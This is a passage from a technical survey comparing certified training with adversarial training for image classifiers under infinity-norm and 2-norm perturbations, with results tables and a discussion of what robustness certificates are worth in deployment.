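Adversarial training did best in every row except the one for 8/255, where two interval-based methods were about 2 points ahead. Even there, its clean accuracy was higher, at about 76% compared with 46%. At 2/255, the best certified method trailed by 5 points under attack and by about 17 points on clean images. In the 2-norm at 36/255, it trailed by 15 points under attack and about 25 on clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, certified training trailed by up to 20 points under attack and up to 35 on clean images.

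On MNIST, by contrast, certified training did better than adversarial training in the infinity norm. At radius 0.3, improved IBP kept 94.2% accuracy under attack and adversarial training kept 90.5%. At 0.4, the figures were 89.6% and 67.9%, and improved IBP lowered clean accuracy by only 1.6 points. In the 2-norm, adversarial training was ahead on MNIST too, with 95.2% at radius 1.0 compared with 80.7% for the best certified method.

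The best relaxation also depended on the norm. Intervals beat Wong and Kolter's tighter relaxation at 8/255 in the infinity-norm, in line with the paradox of certified training, but did far worse in the 2-norm. This is probably because a 2-norm attacker has to share one budget among all the pixels, and intervals lose that limit after the first layer by giving each unit its own range.

### Three proposed causes

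De Bartolomeis and colleagues suggest that the gap depends on three factors: the perturbation radius, how directly the attacker can push an input towards the decision boundary, and how close together the classes lie. They tested these by comparing adversarial training with Wong and Kolter's relaxation, partly on CIFAR-10 and partly on an artificial problem. In the artificial problem, the two classes lie on concentric spheres in ten dimensions, and a network with 100 hidden units has to distinguish them.

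In experiments that varied the direction of attack, the attacker could move along any one of k random perpendicular lines, up to a fixed distance. Adding lines makes it more likely that one points towards the boundary, without changing the maximum distance. A search along each line finds the true worst case, so these results do not depend on the quality of an attack. With more lines, the gap on the spheres grew to 25 points in clean accuracy and 45 in robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it grew to 15 points in clean accuracy and 5 in robust accuracy.

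A larger radius also widened the gap on both datasets. Moving the spheres closer together widened it to as much as 30 points in clean accuracy and 35 under attack. This test was possible only on the artificial data, because the distance between CIFAR-10's classes is fixed.

All three changes increased the number of unstable ReLUs during training, and relaxations lose precision at those units. The explanation is plausible but rests on a correlation because, as the group acknowledges, one cannot change the number of unstable ReLUs without changing something else about the network. The direction measure also cannot explain why the gap is larger in the 2-norm. It depends only on the directions available to the attacker, and it gives the cube and the ball the same score because both allow a short step in every direction.

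### Interval losses tuned for accuracy under attack

Certified-training methods are normally tuned for certificates, but in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) tuned them for accuracy under AutoAttack. They were particularly interested in catastrophic overfitting, a failure of fast adversarial training.

PGD training needs several attack steps per image. Training with the one-step fast gradient sign method is quicker, but the network can learn to resist only that one-step attack. When De Palma and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet this way on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its accuracy under stronger attacks dropped to almost zero about halfway through training. At 24/255, it was zero by the third epoch.

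Networks that have collapsed in this way are far from linear inside the cube, and they tend to have wide interval bounds. De Palma and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the intervals. One option was MTL-IBP, the weighted sum of attack loss and interval loss. Another, Exp-IBP, multiplies the two:

loss = (attack loss)^(1 − α) × (interval loss)^α

In deep networks, the product is easier to control than a weighted sum. At the start of training, the interval loss of the 18-layer ResNet was more than 10¹⁰ times that of CNN7. In a weighted sum, a term this large either dominates the attack loss or needs a weight so small that the term has too little effect later in training. With α = 0.1, a ten-billion-fold increase in the interval loss raises the Exp-IBP loss only tenfold.

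Their third option, ForwAbs, is simpler still. It estimates the interval widths by ignoring the ReLUs:

δ₁ = 2ε|W₁|1,  δₖ = |Wₖ|δₖ₋₁

where 1 is a vector of ones. The loss is the attack loss plus a constant times the sum of the widths at the output. This takes one pass through the network, compared with about two for interval bounds.

All three penalties prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at both radii. They also worked with N-FGSM, a one-step attack with added noise that normally avoids the collapse at small radii but not at large ones. At 24/255, the resulting ResNets were more accurate under AutoAttack than one trained with five PGD steps, and took less time to train.

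The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for CNN7 with a longer schedule of 160 epochs. All radii are in the infinity norm.

| Training of CNN7 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ten steps | 40.1% | 21.1% | 15.1% | 6.2% |
| PGD, five steps | 37.3% | 18.2% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| N-FGSM | 37.8% | 7.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.9% | 17.6% | 14.4% | 4.3% |
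| IBP alone | 29.4% | 21.7% | 16.7% | 3.8% |

At 24/255 on CIFAR-10, interval training, which uses no attacks, beat ten-step PGD training. Intervals alone certified the interval-trained network on 16.6% of the test images, more than the PGD-trained network classified correctly under attack. The lead at 16/255 is within the variation between runs. These radii are very large, and accuracies of 15–20% on ten classes have little practical use.

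The benefits did not extend to harder data. On CIFAR-100, PGD training was better than every interval-based method, which De Palma and colleagues attribute to the larger number of classes. The penalties prevented the 18-layer ResNet from collapsing on that dataset, but they lowered its average accuracy under attack at radii below 24/255, for which they had not been tuned. On SVHN, N-FGSM did not collapse on its own, but adding MTL-IBP made it collapse at 12/255. Tuning for accuracy under attack also lowered clean accuracy considerably.

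At 8/255, the two studies disagree about whether certified training can match adversarial training on a small network. Interval-based methods were slightly ahead on the small ResNet but almost 11 points behind on CNN7. The results differ mainly because the adversarially trained networks reached 30.2% on the small ResNet and 40.1% on CNN7. De Palma and colleagues criticise the earlier comparison for using inconsistent schedules and optimisers. Their own interval-trained network was not strong either, since Kaulen and colleagues certified 35.4% with a retuned version. According to De Palma and colleagues, CTBench had also found several certified methods ahead of PGD training at this radius. The ranking therefore probably depends on how carefully each method is tuned.

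### The distance to the best uncertified networks

The gap is much wider when adversarial training can use any network. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 networks on the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 list for an infinity-norm radius of 8/255, all published between 2018 and 2024. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a page that collects benchmark results, gives 71.1% for a WideResNet-70-16 (a residual network with 70 layers and 16 times the usual width), so the top score must be at least that high. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) places a deeper network, the WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues, first on the leaderboard.

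Of the certified-training methods above, Exp-IBP and ForwAbs had the best AutoAttack results at this radius, about 38% on CNN7, but interval bounds certified none of the test images for those networks. Among the networks above that were trained for certificates, the best measured result is 32.7%, for CROWN-IBP on the small ResNet. SortNet certifies 40.4% of the test images and has a clean accuracy of 54.8%, so its accuracy under any attack of this radius must lie between those two figures. That is better than the certified-training results above, but at least 16 points below the WideResNet. By the same reasoning, the accuracy of AD-CERT, the distillation method of Melis and colleagues, lies between 35.8% and 53.7%.

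Most of this distance seems to come from being confined to small networks and the training that suits them, rather than from having to provide a proof. Ten-step PGD training on CNN7 reached 40.1%, 31 points below the WideResNet with the same attack, norm and radius. AD-CERT also uses CNN7, and its certificates guarantee that it trails the PGD-trained CNN7 by less than 5 points under attack. A better adversarial training recipe might raise the 40.1%.

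Network size is only part of the explanation. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a WideResNet-28-10 with 63.4% accuracy under AutoAttack and a WideResNet-70-16 with 66.1%, both leaderboard networks trained with the same 2021 method. The first is already fairly large, and the second, though much larger, is only 2.7 points more accurate under attack. The second also classified 88.7% of clean images correctly, far more than any network certified at 8/255.

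### Why equal radii are not equal threats

RobustBench has a separate list for the 2-norm at radius 0.5, and its scores are not comparable with those at 8/255 in the infinity norm. At radius 0.5, an infinity-norm attacker can turn every CIFAR-10 picture grey, while a 2-norm attacker can change one colour value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by about 2.3/255 each. An infinity-norm attacker can make every change available to a 2-norm attacker with the same radius, because the 2-norm ball lies inside the infinity-norm cube.

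At the radii researchers normally use, neither the infinity-norm cube nor the 2-norm ball contains the other. In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) ran PGD against an ordinary MNIST network at an infinity-norm radius of 0.1 and a 2-norm radius of 0.5. All 9,984 infinity-norm attacks ended outside the ball, and 98.95% of the same number of 2-norm attacks ended outside the cube. A certificate for one region therefore covers almost none of the attacks found in the other.

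### Certified in one norm, tested in the other

Jiang and colleagues trained separate CNN7 networks for the two norms and used a complete verifier to test each network under both norms. They trained the infinity-norm networks with SABR and the 2-norm networks with a version of SABR that finds the attacked image with a 2-norm attack. The figures below are certified accuracies on 1,000 test images for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and only 170 for Tiny ImageNet.

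| Dataset | Trained for | Clean accuracy | Certified, infinity norm | Certified, 2-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | infinity norm, 0.3 | 98.7% | 92.1% at 0.3 | 69.6% at 1.0 |
| MNIST | 2-norm, 1.0 | 99.4% | 0.0% at 0.3 | 94.5% at 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | infinity norm, 2/255 | 79.2% | 60.3% at 2/255 | 67.3% at 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2-norm, 0.25 | 82.1% | 5.8% at 2/255 | 71.4% at 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | infinity norm, 8/255 | 51.8% | 36.3% at 8/255 | 6.0% at 0.5 |
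| CIFAR-10 | 2-norm, 0.5 | 78.6% | 0.0% at 8/255 | 56.5% at 0.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | infinity norm, 1/255 | 28.3% | 19.4% at 1/255 | 19.4% at 36/255 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2-norm, 36/255 | 36.2% | 2.9% at 1/255 | 30.6% at 36/255 |

Networks trained for small infinity-norm radii also had good certified accuracy in the 2-norm. On CIFAR-10, the network trained for 2/255 came within about 4 points of the network trained for the 2-norm. Networks trained for the larger infinity-norm radii had almost no certified accuracy in the 2-norm. The 2-norm networks had little or no certified accuracy in the infinity norm on any dataset.

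Low certified accuracy does not prove that attacks succeed, but 2-norm attacks did expose the same kind of weakness in RobustOpt in the 2018 SVHN comparison.

A network can also be trained for both norms at once. The simplest methods of Jiang and colleagues add the two losses or use the larger one. Their more elaborate method, CURE-Scratch, also penalises differences between the two norms' bounds on the margins, but only for images that already have certificates. In each layer, it mixes in part of the update from ordinary training where that update points in a similar direction to the one from certified training.

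These methods were compared by the share of CIFAR-10 images certified in all three norms at once, with radii of 8/255 in the infinity norm, 0.5 in the 2-norm and 1.0 in the 1-norm. This share was 3.5% after infinity-norm training, 16.8% when training used the larger loss and 26.3% for CURE-Scratch. Compared with infinity-norm training, CURE-Scratch lost only about 2 points each of clean accuracy and infinity-norm certified accuracy. However, it certified 28.1% in the 2-norm, half as much as the network trained for that norm. Briefly fine-tuning an infinity-norm network with the same loss gave the best combined result, 29.3%, but lowered clean accuracy from 51.8% to 40.2%.

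### The defences side by side

The table below gives CIFAR-10 results for the main types of defence. "Not found" means that no measurement turned up, though one may exist. Kai Hu and colleagues published the 2-norm Lipschitz network in 2023, and its figure comes from Jiang and colleagues.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified, infinity norm 8/255 | Under AutoAttack, infinity norm 8/255 | Certified, 2-norm 0.5 | Under attack, 2-norm 0.5 |
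|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, CNN7 | not found | 29.0% | 29.4% | not found | not found |
| SABR, CNN7 | 51.8% | 36.3% | not found | 6.0% | not found |
| SortNet, Lipschitz in the infinity norm | 54.8% | 40.4% | not found | not found | not found |
| Lipschitz network for the 2-norm | not found | not found | not found | 52.2% | not found |
| 2-norm certified training, CNN7 | 78.6% | 0.0% | not found | 56.5% | not found |
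| Smoothing with a diffusion model | not found | below 35.5%, by conversion | not found | 65.5% | not found |
| Ten-step PGD, CNN7 | not found | 0.0%, with intervals | 40.1% | not found | not found |

The best certificate in each norm comes from a defence built for that norm. Smoothing's 65.5% holds with high probability, while the other certificates are deterministic. CNN7 was developed for infinity-norm work, so it is unexpected that its 56.5% is a little above the Lipschitz network's 52.2%. The CNN7 figure comes from only 1,000 images and needs a slow verifier, while a Lipschitz network gets its certificate from a single run.

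Too many measurements are missing to rank the three families under attack. The missing measurements matter least for interval training (IBP) at large radii. At 8/255, IBP's certified accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack differ by only 0.4 points, and its true robust accuracy lies between them. The 40.1% for PGD training is only an upper limit, and a stronger attack could lower it.

### What a certificate is worth in use

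Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates do not yet make a deployed model secure and could even harm security. Benchmarks count only certified answers that match a known correct label, but in deployment the correct label is unknown. A certificate then gives only the distance within which the network's answer stays the same, and that answer may be wrong or the result of an attack. Their extreme example is a classifier that always chooses the same class with a score of 0.75, which can certify every input even though the certificates are useless.

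Cullen and colleagues also raise several practical problems. An attacker who can see the certificates knows where not to look for adversarial examples. Certified radii are often so small that invisible changes can fall outside them, and a certificate in one norm does not rule out attacks in another. The researchers use the term "security theatre" for the risk that users who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections.

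The test Wong and Kolter proposed for unlabelled inputs answers part of the main argument. If the network's answer is certified at radius ε, an attacker limited to ε cannot have changed it. A successful attack can therefore be certified only if it changes the input by more than the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues accept that an attacker known to be within the radius cannot change the prediction. The classifier that always gives the same answer is not a problem for certified accuracy either, since it would score 10% on CIFAR-10.

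The concern about helping attackers applies mainly when they do not have the network's weights, because attackers who have the weights can compute the certificates themselves. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, which would help only against attackers without the weights.

Their point about coverage is harder to answer. Jiang and colleagues tested CNN7 networks on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who could replace a patch of 2×2 pixels. The infinity-norm network had zero certified accuracy, and the best multi-norm network reached 16.0%. Real attacks can also make large changes to a few pixels, as when someone puts a sticker on a road sign. A certificate is useful only if its norm and radius describe what an attacker can realistically do, and standard benchmarks do not establish that they do.

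Cullen and colleagues answer the objection that partial protection is better than none by arguing that a misunderstood guarantee could lead people to stop improving their models or looking for other defences. They are predicting how users will behave, and the studies they cite on user expectations concern privacy systems, not certified classifiers. Their proposals include reporting time, memory and scope for parallel computation in a common format, testing on more varied data, and writing certification software that outsiders can audit. The existing verification competition, VNN-COMP, compares methods that propagate bounds through a network but leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz networks.

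False confidence is most dangerous when a defence is accurate enough to be deployed. A CIFAR-10 network certified at 8/255 in the infinity norm misclassifies about 45% of clean images, so few people would rely on it. The diffusion-based smoothing method is accurate enough on ImageNet to be a more plausible starting point for a product. For ordinary 224×224 image files, however, its certificates at a 2-norm radius of 0.5 do not cover changing every colour value by one step.
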